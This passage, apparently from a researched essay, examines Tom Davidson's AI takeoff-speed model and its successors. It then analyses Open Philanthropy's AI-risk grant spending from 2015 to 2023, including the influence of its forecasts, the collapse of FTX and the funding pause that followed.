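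The example is cruder than Davidson's model, which includes diminishing returns to research, stronger speed-ups and a delay between designing better chips and producing them. But it shortens the crossing 2.5-fold, about the same reduction as in his simulations. His own estimates also started at eight years. Adding more realistic limits on human investment lengthened that to 12, and accounting for AI's help then cut it to five. Allowing for uncertainty reduced it to three. He ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs and rejected those in which the AI of the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This excluded many of the widest gaps and brought the median gap down to 3.3 orders of magnitude. He also allowed for the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

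### Probabilities and dates

Davidson used his judgment to adjust the simulation results into his own probabilities. He made a takeoff of under a year more likely, because AI progress might jump, and lengthened most other takeoffs by about 30% to allow for delays. The announcement post gives the resulting probabilities, all conditional on AGI arriving by 2100.

| | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
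|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the whole economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research only | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Whole economy, if AGI takes about 10³¹ FLOP | 40% | 70% | 90% |

The takeoffs in the second row are slower because they are measured from an earlier point. By the time AI can do a fifth of the tasks in the whole economy, it will probably be doing more than a fifth of AI research. Davidson guessed that AI research would then be 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI's help.

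The simulations also gave dates for AI that can readily automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson took the training requirement from Cotra's distribution and raised it tenfold because he considered AGI harder to build than transformative AI. He then reran the simulations with a much lower requirement.

| Probability | Median requirement 10³⁶ FLOP | Median requirement 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 2027 |
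| 20% | 2032 | 2028 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 |

The lower requirement moves the median by ten years, as much as all of Davidson's additions to Cotra's model. That requirement is close to the median of Cotra's short-horizon anchor, which the success of language models has made more plausible. Even the central results changed between versions of the model. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median date of 2045 and a median takeoff of 3.6 years.

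Davidson tested each input by moving it from a cautious value to an aggressive one. These mattered most for the length of takeoff, in this order:

1. The effective compute needed to train AGI.
2. The size of the gap.
3. How much progress suffers when more researchers work in parallel.
4. How much software improves for a given amount of research.
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work.
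6. How far the remaining human tasks hold research back.
7. How far a smaller model can make up for its size by thinking for longer.

The first is the quantity Cotra estimated from biology, so her most uncertain number was also the most important one here. If AGI is easy to build, takeoff is fast for two reasons. The gap must be small, because AI has less total distance left to cover. And the largest training run would still use a small share of the world's chips, so companies could cross much of the gap by using more chips.

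Davidson thought that, unless people chose to slow down, it would probably take less than a year to go from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. He estimated that there would be enough computers to run enormous numbers of AI researchers, and that the first doubling of software quality after AGI might take a month or less.

### What might slow or break the loop

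**Bottleneck tasks.** Users who expect a few hard-to-automate tasks to hold back the whole economy can enter a more negative ρ, though Davidson's model already has strong bottlenecks. If unlimited copies of AI did all cognitive work but there was no additional machinery, the economy would grow only about sixfold, by what he called a wild guess. Hardware research would increase about a hundredfold, so bottlenecks that hold back the economy might do little to slow AI progress. Davidson became less worried that AI might automate 90% of tasks and get stuck on the rest, because he came to think that such AI would speed up research and attract so much money that the last 10% would soon be automated too.

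That reply works if the last tasks need only more of the same progress, but not if they need something computation can't provide, such as data from slow physical processes. Davidson listed the model's omission of data as a limitation. He also had little evidence on how strong bottlenecks are. The economists Jones and Tonetti later used the same kind of production function but fitted it to measurements of past automation, which is a better way to choose ρ than guessing. They simulated one future in which AI continues the historical pattern and another in which all work automates as fast as the computer industry has.

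Another reason for doubt is that AI took decades to go from human beginner to champion level in chess, Go and draughts. A framework in which AI crosses the human range on most valuable work in under ten years needs a good explanation for the difference. Davidson suggested that the relevant range is narrower, since only the best players get paid, and that AI did not help improve the game-playing systems. He still considered this a very important question for further research.

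Software research requires computers as well as ideas, and a million AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson's model allows for this by treating computation for experiments as a kind of capital. The reviewer thought the problem might be milder than it looks, because researchers can often predict from much smaller tests how a new design will perform at full size. In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) found possible workarounds for this bottleneck and for another, that training a new system from scratch takes months. Nobody has shown how effective these workarounds would be with AI doing all the research, so the need for experiments remains one of the better reasons to expect a slower takeoff.

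**Fixed training requirements.** The framework assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, and that better ideas only reduce that amount. The reviewer doubted this because new techniques such as "chain of thought", in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, seemed to be a different kind of change that no measure of efficiency would capture. The reviewer wouldn't have been shocked if one more technique like that had produced AGI within a few years. Companies have since built their leading systems around long reasoning. Davidson's framework can represent long reasoning as extra thinking time that substitutes for extra training, and he estimated that this could bring AGI forward by about five years.

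The reviewer also objected to multiplying S by H. In one published comparison, transformers (the design behind modern language models) had a larger advantage over an older kind of network as the amount of computation grew. Going from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP would make that improvement about 150 times more valuable, and three such improvements would add a factor of several million. If algorithms improve fastest on the hardest tasks, as later research found, the model understates progress towards AGI.

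Davidson had less excuse than Cotra for underestimating software progress. He cited estimates that the efficiency of image classifiers was doubling every 10 to 16 months, and he thought language models were, if anything, improving faster. Yet like Cotra, he assumed that the efficiency of software for AGI had been doubling only every 2.5 years, which he described as conservative. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI two to five years closer.

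### The successor models

Davidson chose by hand how investors would behave before and after they "woke up", and called these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI tried to replace them with economics. *GATE* (2025) models an economy that invests in chips, research and everything else in the amounts that maximise the value of consumption over time. Expanding too quickly costs extra, so investors can't build chip factories instantly. Users can also make investors uncertain about how much computation full automation requires, which tends to reduce investment, and can choose whether displaced workers find other tasks or leave the workforce. The model still leaves out data, and its list of tasks never changes.

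Ryan Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, thought that *GATE* modeled how AI revenue pays for new chip factories better than Davidson's model did. Greenblatt's main criticism was that *GATE* made "fatal assumptions" that amounted to ignoring AI much faster or more capable than people. When Greenblatt ran the model, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than Greenblatt's own median expectation. Greenblatt spent about three hours on the review and skipped parts of the paper. If the criticism is right, *GATE* is more useful for the early part of takeoff than for the end, where Davidson's loop runs fastest.

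Davidson later worked on the end of the process at Forethought, a research organisation. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, splits his single loop into separate ones for software, chip design and chip production. The software loop matters most for speed because it needs no new factories. Whether it accelerates depends largely on the fourth input in the list above. Once AI does all the research, each doubling of research has to produce more than one doubling of software, or progress slows down. Davidson's 2023 figure was 1.25, slightly above the threshold.

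In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, he and a co-author estimated how much AI could advance through software improvements alone after it had fully automated AI research. They thought it about 60% likely that AI would make more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about 20% likely that it would make more than ten years' worth in that time. They called their model extremely basic and had little confidence in the specific numbers.

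The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, replaced the share of economic tasks as a measure with milestones within AI research, starting with the full automation of coding. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put that milestone about three to five years later than the group's previous model, built for *AI 2027*. Much of the delay came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. Davidson's loop relies on the same early speed-ups, so a similar correction would lengthen his takeoff too.

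METR responded with a simpler model. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), one input in the AI Futures model can move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. This input is whether each doubling in the length of tasks AI can do comes more easily than the last. METR expected that directly measuring how much AI speeds up people's work would give much tighter estimates. Three years after Davidson's report, modellers had replaced the most uncertain input with others that were nearly as uncertain, but the new ones concern the performance of existing AI systems, which researchers can test.

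### From spreadsheet to publication

Davidson posted the report two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it was essentially final well before the release, according to a commenter who was "heavily involved in the engineering". In the discussion beneath *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, the commenter wrote that Davidson had the basic model and argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 at the latest, then spent a year adding features, collecting feedback and checking the results.

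Davidson posted the public draft on 23 January 2023, and Open Philanthropy put the report on its website on 27 June. By then, Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* had listed the work among the research published by staff.

People outside Open Philanthropy did much of the engineering. According to *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, Epoch AI's staff coded the model, ran the simulations, wrote the mathematical description and built a website where anyone could change the inputs and see new results. Davidson credited Jaime Sevilla, Eduardo Infante Roldán and others at Epoch AI for this work, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long written about the future of AI, for many of the core ideas. Some outsiders therefore also knew the argument before the public did.

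Open Philanthropy had not yet decided whether to publish the report when it was reviewed, though the reviewer leaned towards publication. The reviewer's form has a section for advice on "infohazards", meaning harm that the information itself might do, and a request for permission to print the answers *if* the report comes out. This supports a more ordinary explanation of the timing than the suspicion that Open Philanthropy held the report back until short timelines became respectable. Another commenter in the same discussion also pointed out that two months is very little time for a large organisation to notice a change in the public mood, reverse its policy and polish a long report.

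The accounts of the drafting are recollections from 2025, and nobody has published the 2021 spreadsheet or the dates it produced. But the accounts fit the other evidence. Davidson had finished his previous report in mid-2021, and a model this elaborate takes longer than two months to build and review. He thanked Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI grants, and Cotra for feedback, but did not say when they gave it.

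So Open Philanthropy had an argument for dates earlier than Cotra's 2050 about a year before the public saw it. Cotra had also publicly moved her median to 2040 by the time ChatGPT appeared. Yudkowsky's claim that the organisation's thinking centred on a 30-year timeline fits 2020 much better than 2022.

The dates available inside Open Philanthropy were earlier than Cotra's, but a median of 2043 was still two decades away. Getting a median in the early 2030s meant rejecting Cotra's training requirement as well as accepting Davidson's feedback loop. One commenter defended Open Philanthropy by saying that Cotra's forecast was too late mainly because it ignored AI's help with research, and that Davidson had pointed this out. Davidson did point it out, but the largest measured error up to 2025 was in the speed of algorithmic progress, before AI was doing much of the research, and he carried that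 error into his own model.

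## What was spent on AI, year by year

Open Philanthropy's grants to reduce AI risk rose from about $14 million in 2020 to about $80 million in 2021, slipped to $72 million in 2022 and fell by roughly a third in 2023. These changes came after the first forecasting reports came out in 2020, but they don't clearly show that the forecasts set the pace of spending. Most of the 2021 increase went to a think tank that Open Philanthropy had backed since before any of the reports existed.

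The main evidence is Open Philanthropy's public grants database, which lists each grant's recipient, amount, date and "focus area". The relevant focus area is "Potential Risks from Advanced AI".

### Nine years of grants

Amounts are in millions of dollars, without adjustment for inflation.

| Year | AI grants | Without five large recipients | Largest grant | Forecasting reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
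| 2015 | 1 | 1 | Future of Life Institute, 1.2 | |
| 2016 | 7 | 1 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, 5.6 | |
| 2017 | 43 | 13 | OpenAI, 30 | |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 | Open Phil AI Fellowship, about 1.1 | |
| 2019 | 63 | 8 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 55 | |
| 2020 | 14 | 14 | Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 7.7 | Roodman on growth; Carlsmith on the brain; Cotra's draft |
| 2021 | 80 | 12 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, 38.9 | Davidson on base rates and on growth; Carlsmith on risk |
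| 2022 | 72 | 48 | Alignment projects using deep learning, 14.5 | Cotra's update |
| 2023 | 46 | 41 | Apparently the RAND Corporation, 10.5 | Davidson on takeoff |

The totals up to 2021 are approximate sums of the larger published grants, and each could be off by a few million dollars. The 2022 total is the sum of 47 individual grants. The 2023 total comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, which also puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants at $336 million in all. The nine totals in the table add up to $330 million, so they can't be far out overall. (RAND's grant was for work on emerging technologies in general, so part of it may not belong under AI.)

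A few grants make up most of the money. In 2022, the top three accounted for more than half of the total, while the smallest 21 added up to $2.2 million. The overview gives a median AI safety grant of about $257,000 and an average of $1.67 million, which implies about 200 grants. One very large grant can therefore double the annual total, while a typical grant has almost no effect on it.

### The five large recipients

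The third column of the table leaves out every grant of $5 million or more to these five organisations:

- **OpenAI** received $30 million in 2017, to be paid over three years. That was about 70% of the year's total.
- **The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)**, a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the US government on technology and national security, received $55 million over five years in January 2019. Open Philanthropy gave it another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August.
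- **The Center for Human-Compatible AI**, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, received $5.6 million in 2016 and $11.4 million in 2021.
- **Redwood Research**, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, received $9.4 million in 2021, $10.7 million in 2022 and $5.3 million in 2023.
- **The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT)** received $13.3 million in March 2022 for research on trends in AI and computing.

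Without these grants, the peaks of 2017 and 2019 mostly disappear, and so does the jump in 2021, when three of the five recipients received about 85% of the money. The remaining spending is fairly flat from 2019 to 2021, at $8 million to $14 million a year, and then rises fourfold in 2022.

The shorter series leaves out money that Open Philanthropy did spend, so it shouldn't be treated as the true one. A convincing forecast might also lead a funder to make a large grant to a new organisation, and Redwood and MIT received their first large grants after Cotra's draft. If their grants are included and only the three recipients with large grants before 2020 are excluded, the totals are $14 million in 2020, $22 million in 2021, $72 million in 2022 and $46 million in 2023. The big change still came in 2022.

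Part of the unevenness comes from bookkeeping, because the database puts the whole of a multi-year grant in the year of the award. Spreading the OpenAI grant over three years and the first CSET grant over five gives a better idea of what recipients had to spend:

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By year of award | 43 | 4 | 63 | 14 |
| With the two grants spread out | 23 | 14 | 29 | 25 |

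The first row suggests that Open Philanthropy lost interest in AI in 2018 and again in 2020, while the second shows fairly steady support for the field in the three years before the reports could have had any effect.

### AI's share of all giving

Open Philanthropy's total grantmaking also grew quickly. Karnofsky reported over $200 million in grants for 2020, Karnofsky and Berger over $400 million for 2021, and Berger over $650 million for 2022. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) reported more than $750 million for 2023.

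| Year | All grants | AI share | AI share without the five recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | over $200 million | 7% | 7% |
| 2021 | over $400 million | 20% | 3% |
| 2022 | over $650 million | 11% | 7% |
| 2023 | over $750 million | 6% | 5% |

The shares are slightly too high because each total is a minimum. Ordinary AI grants more than tripled between 2020 and 2022, but so did the rest of the total, so their share was the same in both years.

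Berger said that roughly 70% of Open Philanthropy's giving over its history through 2022 had gone to global health and wellbeing and 30% to the longtermist portfolio. Open Philanthropy only decided in the autumn of 2022 to review how it should divide funds between the two. According to the overview, AI safety received about 12% of all giving, or about two-fifths of the longtermist share. Biosecurity and community building received most of the rest of that share.

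AI dominated Open Philanthropy's longtermist portfolio less than its reputation suggests. In March 2021, *AMA* (Grimes, 2021) collected questions for Karnofsky from people in effective altruism. One questioner had estimated that Open Philanthropy spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity, compared with about $19 at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller fund with similar aims.

### What the database misses

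The largest omission is community building. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made 44 grants worth $72.5 million under "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", almost exactly as much as it spent under the AI heading. Some of this money, such as support for translating writing on effective altruism, had little to do with AI. But $4.5 million went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, the site where Cotra posted her draft. Another $7.8 million went to Effective Altruism Funds to pass on to others. Effective Altruism Funds' Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its 2022 money from Open Philanthropy, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, and about half of the fund's spending since 2017 had gone to AI.

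The exact share of the $72.5 million that belongs with AI is unknown. If a third of it does, Open Philanthropy's actual spending on AI risk in 2022 was close to $100 million. A forecast that made AI seem more urgent could easily have led Open Philanthropy to spend more on recruiting students into the field, and that spending would be counted in the $72.5 million rather than under AI.

There are other problems with the grant labels. When Vasco Grilo analysed the AI grants in 2022, the website, which he used, listed 107, while only three grants in the downloadable database carried the AI label. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists grants for which AI governance was at least part of the motive, a looser test than a single focus area. Labels outside AI can also mislead. One participant in the 2021 question session found that "scientific research" had received $66 million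 since January 2020, more than any other focus area. Others replied that most of these grants were for things like malaria and vaccines, so the label described the method rather than the cause.

The yearly totals also depend on how grants are dated. Karnofsky and Berger counted a major MIT grant for research on AI and computing among the highlights of 2021. This is apparently the $13.3 million grant that the database dates to March 2022. Moving it to 2021 would turn a small decline from 2021 to 2022 into a steep one, from $93 million to $59 million.

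Spending in recent years also tends to look too low, because Open Philanthropy publishes many grants months after awarding them and never publishes some of them. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) thought that as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks might still be missing. Amounts can also change later. Open Philanthropy updated the $113,372 total in its *AI funding for individuals work and study support* in March 2023, a year after the award. The database covers only grants, so it leaves out work that Open Philanthropy bought under contract and the salaries of its own analysts.

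The delay in publishing probably makes the table's 2023 figure too low. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a later count from the same database, covers only technical research, excluding grants for policy work and for testing AI systems. Its totals are $62.1 million for 2022 and $43.4 million for 2023. The 2022 total is close to the table's, which comes to $61.2 million without the eight grants that are plainly about policy. The 2023 total would leave less than $3 million of the table's figure for all policy and testing grants, which seems far too little when policy alone had received $11 million the year before. The true total for 2023 was therefore probably nearer $55 million than $46 million, which is still a clear fall from 2022.

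Berger described the same years differently, writing that grantmaking across the longtermist portfolio had grown more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022 and hadn't increased much in 2023. The sevenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the database if he meant total dollars awarded. Seven times CSET's 2019 grant alone is $385 million, but Open Philanthropy had only about $300 million for everything else in 2022 after allocating $350 million to charities that GiveWell recommended. Berger may have been counting the number of grants, or leaving out CSET as a special case. Without the five large recipients, AI grants grew about sixfold over those years, which is close to his figure.

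### A straight line through seven points

In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) fitted a straight line to the annual totals from 2015 to 2021, adjusted to 2020 prices. The line rises by $9.3 million a year. Its R² is 0.42, so it accounts for 42% of the variation between years. The p-value is 0.11, so if there were no underlying trend, chance would produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about one time in nine.

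Grilo summarised this as 90% confidence that annual spending had grown, which is more than a p-value can show. The standard error of the slope is $4.9 million, which with only seven data points gives a 95% range from a fall of $3 million a year to a rise of $22 million a year. He found no trend in the size of individual grants.

The rounded totals in the table give almost the same line, with a slope of $9.7 million and an R² of 0.43. The trend depends heavily on the timing of one grant. If Open Philanthropy had awarded CSET's $38.9 million renewal in January 2022 instead of August 2021, the total for 2021 would be $41 million, the slope would be over 40% lower, at $5.5 million, and the R² would be 0.24.

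Grilo extended his line to $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. The same line implies about $71 million for 2022, which was almost exactly right, and $82 million for 2023, which was much too high even if the real figure was $55 million. The 2022 figure was accurate largely by luck, since the earlier totals scatter widely around the line. Still, the 2022 total needs no special explanation, because someone who knew nothing about the reports could have predicted it from the grants up to 2021.

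The regression can't test the reports' influence. Its data end in 2021, so they cover only one full year after Cotra's draft, and that year includes the large CSET renewal.

### Before and after the reports

A report can change spending only after leaders and grantmakers read it and change their minds, and someone then finds a suitable recipient, investigates it and gets the grant approved. This might take from a few months to a couple of years. Staff also read drafts before the public did, so an effect could begin slightly before publication. Any effect of the reports from 2020 and early 2021 would most likely appear in 2021 and 2022. Davidson's work on takeoff was circulating in 2022 and came out in 2023, so much of any effect it had would fall after the end of the series.

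A successful report might raise spending to a new level, make it grow faster from then on, or change what kind of work gets funded.

Open Philanthropy's AI grants rose from an average of $22 million a year in 2015–2020 to $66 million a year in 2021–2023. But the 2021 grants to CSET continued a commitment from January 2019, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI had been a grantee since 2016. The reports may have made Open Philanthropy more willing to renew, but it often renews grants to organisations it likes, so the reports aren't needed to explain the renewals.

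The rise in 2022 is better evidence that the reports affected funding, because it came at about the right time and doesn't depend on the old grantees. Open Philanthropy funded a large batch of alignment projects that year through an open call, and it made many more small grants than before. But other parts of the organisation expanded just as fast. Its support for GiveWell's recommendations went from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, which AI forecasts can't explain. An effect specific to AI should have raised AI's share of total giving. That share was the same in 2022 as in 2020 if the five large recipients are left out, and rose from 7% to 11% if Redwood and MIT are included. The second figure is about the largest effect the totals can support.

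There is no sign of lasting faster growth in AI spending. By the end of January 2023, Cotra had moved her median forecast ten years earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Davidson had posted his takeoff report, but spending on AI then fell. Shorter forecasts were not enough to offset whatever held spending back in 2023, which the next section discusses.

One programme allows a comparison that the largest grants can't distort. Open Philanthropy ran a fellowship for doctoral students in AI every year from 2018 to 2022. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, it spent these amounts:

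| Class | Amount |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2,325,000 |
| 2020 | $2,300,000 |
| 2021 | $1,000,000 |
| 2022 | $1,840,000 |

The two classes after the first reports cost less than the two before them, though the 2022 class cost more than the first class did in 2018 (about $1.1 million). Having fewer good applicants could explain the drop, so it isn't strong evidence against the reports. It does show that greater confidence in short timelines didn't raise spending in every area.

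Spending could also be expected to change little even if everyone at Open Philanthropy took the reports seriously, because the first round largely supported Karnofsky's 2016 estimate and so gave no reason to change plans. The reports could have had the most effect by contradicting that estimate. If Cotra's median had been 2150, for example, Open Philanthropy might have cut its AI programme. If so, the steady grants after 2020 were partly a result of the forecasts, but the annual totals would look the same if nobody had read the reports.

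The kind of work that Open Philanthropy funded did change. In 2022 it gave about $5 million, through three organisations, to a training programme for new alignment researchers now known as MATS. It also spent $15.6 million, more than a fifth of that year's AI money, on measuring AI progress. MIT received $13.3 million of this and Epoch AI $2 million, and the rest went to two smaller grants for similar work. Cotra and Davidson had both needed figures on chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, and had found the efficiency figures especially poor. Of the changes in funding, this spending looks most like an effect of their reports, though it suggests more that Open Philanthropy wanted better forecasts than that it was acting on those it had. Epoch AI, whose staff coded the model for Davidson's takeoff report, received its grant in June 2022, seven months before he posted the report.

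## What held AI spending back and what released it

Open Philanthropy's leaders have explained several times why their spending rose and then stalled. They cite a lack of projects worth funding, a lack of staff to assess them, the collapse of another large funder and a steep fall in their own assets, and they say little about forecasts.

### Too few projects, then too few grantmakers

In his review of 2022, Berger wrote that the main limit on longtermist spending had historically been the size and number of good grants available. Cotra had described the same problem in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*, an interview recorded in late 2020 for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy. She said the longtermist side was finding far fewer grants than it wanted because the fields were so small, and called this "a huge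 bottleneck to getting money out the door".

As more people entered these fields, a shortage of staff at Open Philanthropy began to limit its grantmaking. From 2019 to 2022, grantmaking grew sevenfold by Berger's account, while the number of programme staff working on catastrophic risks only doubled. On those figures, each person was handling about three and a half times as much grantmaking. He concluded that Open Philanthropy had hired too slowly and so lacked the staff to pursue the opportunities that appeared once AI risk became a public concern.

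In September 2023, Open Philanthropy (2023) wrote in a hiring notice that its catastrophic-risk teams "feel pinched". It was advertising more than 20 positions, a figure confirmed the next month in a question session with six of its staff. By March 2024, Berger expected the round to produce 10 to 15 hires. He noted that few people had professional experience of such work because few funders had ever paid for it.

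The shortage of grantmakers was worst in technical AI safety. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum guessed that Open Philanthropy had perhaps one full-time grantmaker for the whole subject. Peter Favaloro, who was setting up a new team there, apparently in 2024, agreed that a lack of grantmakers, partly due to the difficulty of hiring technical people, had held back this spending for a year or two. But he said that when his colleagues looked for opportunities they were missing, they were surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for funding.

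It is hard to say which shortage mattered more, since finding and encouraging projects is part of a grantmaker's job. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives an example. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students connected with Stanford were running as a side project. The first cohort had five people, and the programme became MATS, which now trains more than 100 researchers a year. An early grant can therefore relieve a shortage of projects, but this takes years and requires someone with time to make the grant. Even a very confident forecast of short timelines could not have produced many more good grants within a few months, though it could have been a reason to hire grantmakers much earlier.

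### What the last dollar should buy

A funder that can't find enough projects still has to decide how good a project must be to get a grant. Cotra compared grants with the last dollar Open Philanthropy would ever give away, which would do the least good if it funded the best projects first. Every dollar spent now leaves one dollar less at the end, so Open Philanthropy should make any grant that does more good per dollar than that last dollar would, and save the rest of its money.

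To apply this rule, Open Philanthropy had to know how much good its last dollar would do. For global health, it could use GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to extremely poor people, as a benchmark. The recipients are roughly 100 times poorer than the average American, so Cotra estimated that a dollar does about 100 times as much good for them as it would for that American. Open Philanthropy could give GiveDirectly all its money without the return falling much, because so many people are that poor.

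Cotra looked for a longtermist equivalent that could absorb billions and still do a reasonable amount of good. She chose biosecurity because biology is expensive and already employs many people, whereas AI safety had too few people to fund. The money would go towards things like vaccines against whole families of viruses, faster detection and stockpiles. The aim was to start distributing a treatment for a new disease within a few weeks, instead of several months or a year.

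She assumed that civilisation would eventually manage this anyway, so the money would only bring it forward. If the technology arrived in 2040 instead of 2041, the benefit would be some fraction of one year's risk of a civilisation-ending pandemic.

The answer came to about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 10,000. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, that is $25,000 per life, several times what the best health charities spend to save one. Cotra's programme would therefore be a better use of money than global health only for a funder that gives a lot of weight to future generations.

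The hypothetical $10 million AI grant discussed earlier removed one ten-thousandth of the risk from AI. At Carlsmith's 5% risk estimate, the grant costs $2 trillion per world saved, which is 100 times as good as Cotra's last dollar. At the superforecasters' 1%, it costs $10 trillion per world saved, which is still 20 times as good. A funder using Cotra's figure would therefore make the grant under either estimate.

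The estimate used a guess about the risk from pandemics, not a date for transformative AI or a probability that AI would cause a catastrophe. It did not change the pace of spending. Cotra said she had meant it as a conservative figure, to check whether the longtermist side could make reasonable use of all of Open Philanthropy's money. In the short term, that side was still struggling to find grantees.

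Cotra had just begun a version for AI that did draw on her timelines work. It would look for about ten projects that could each absorb a tenth of the money. A colleague was building a model for the health side that recommended giving away a constant share of the funds each year, but Cotra didn't expect this to suit AI. She thought the most opportunities would come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI. Before then, people would know less about the problem and there would be fewer of them to fund. Later, so much other money might have arrived that Open Philanthropy's would matter less.

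This would have linked the forecast directly to the budget. In the same interview Cotra gave a median of 2055, which puts peak spending between 2045 and 2050. Any change in the median moves the peak by the same number of years. But when Open Philanthropy had to set a funding bar in a hurry two years later, it did not use such an estimate.

### A rival funder arrives and collapses

In 2022 the FTX Future Fund quickly became a major funder of work on catastrophic risks and supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy had expected, "very wrongly, in hindsight", that the fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars.

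While the fund existed, it made Open Philanthropy less strict about grants. The best-known example is Wytham Abbey, a building near Oxford that Open Philanthropy helped buy as a venue for workshops and conferences. Berger recalled that its backers had proposed the purchase when FTX was making huge commitments and money seemed plentiful. After FTX collapsed, the grant no longer met the bar, and Open Philanthropy asked the owner to sell.

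FTX failed in November 2022. Open Philanthropy had never received money from FTX, but its estimate of all future philanthropic spending on catastrophic risks fell by more than half. Berger estimated that this more than doubled the good that another dollar could do.

He was assuming *logarithmic returns*, meaning that each doubling of the money in a field adds the same amount of good. Suppose two foundations each give $50 million a year to reduce some risk. Another $1 million raises the total by 1%. If one foundation closes, another $1 million raises the total by 2%, so it does about twice as much good. This makes sense if funders choose the best projects first, because the projects that have just lost their money are then mostly better than the ones nobody had funded yet.

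The same event raises the standard each grant has to meet. The remaining foundation now has to choose among the good projects on both foundations' lists, and its weakest grants may lose funding to projects the other foundation used to support. So Open Philanthropy could reject more applicants and still have a better reason than before to increase the budget.

But Open Philanthropy's own assets were falling too. They lost about half their value over 2022, mostly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, fell. By March 2024 the assets had recovered about half of the loss. A hypothetical foundation with a budget of 100 can illustrate how the two shocks combine. It divides its budget between catastrophic risks and health, which it considers equally important and which both have logarithmic returns. Another funder gives 40 to catastrophic risks, and no one else funds health.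 The foundation then does the most good by bringing each field's total to 70.

| Situation | Foundation's spending on catastrophic risks | On health |
|---|---|---|
| Rival gives 40 to catastrophic risks | 30 | 70 |
| Rival disappears | 50 | 50 |
| Foundation's budget also halves | 25 | 25 |
| Half of the loss comes back | 37.5 | 37.5 |

The first row happens to match how Open Philanthropy had divided its giving through 2022. In the example, the rival's collapse is a reason to spend two-thirds more on catastrophic risks, but after its assets fall, the foundation can afford less than it was spending at the start. Once it has recovered half the loss, it should spend a quarter more than at the start. A funder reasoning this way could cut its spending one year and raise it later without changing its mind about AI.

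Berger had another reason to think the fall in assets should reduce funding for health more than for catastrophic risks. He believed that health grants clustered around the bar, while catastrophic-risk grants varied enormously in quality. If most health grants do between 1 and 1.3 times as much good as the bar requires, while catastrophic-risk grants range up to ten times, raising both bars by 30% would exclude nearly all of the health grants and only a few of the others.

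These arguments depend on how returns change as spending grows, which nobody has measured. Berger described the logarithm as a default for areas without clear data. The arguments also depend on how well FTX was spending its money. Berger wrote of the "rashness and profligacy" of some funding in the FTX era. If many of FTX's projects were poor, their loss of funding left fewer good projects unfunded than the formula implies.

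### The pause and the new bar

Soon after FTX's collapse, Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments, including those on AI. Grantmakers could still approve urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to clear a higher bar. At the end of January, Karnofsky (2023) announced in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* that the short pause had ended about a month earlier, once grantmakers had new guidance.

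He called the exercise behind the guidance "very messy" and "pragmatic". It went as follows:

1. Team leads ranked nearly all the grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX's funders had made. They placed one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Karnofsky then merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leads.
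2. He and his colleagues estimated how much they could spend each year if the longtermist share of the capital had to last between 20 and 50 years. They assumed that this share would be 30% to 50% of the total.
3. They divided the ranking into tiers and considered what it would cost to fund everything down to each one. With "a heavy dose of intuition", they settled on funding everything in tier 4 or better. They would also fund tier 5 in some cases, for instance when a grant took little time to investigate.

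About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending over those 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a single figure for the share that would have qualified. Haydn Belfield, commenting on the post, counted 142 grants from the period worth about $235 million. At 55%, roughly $130 million would have qualified.

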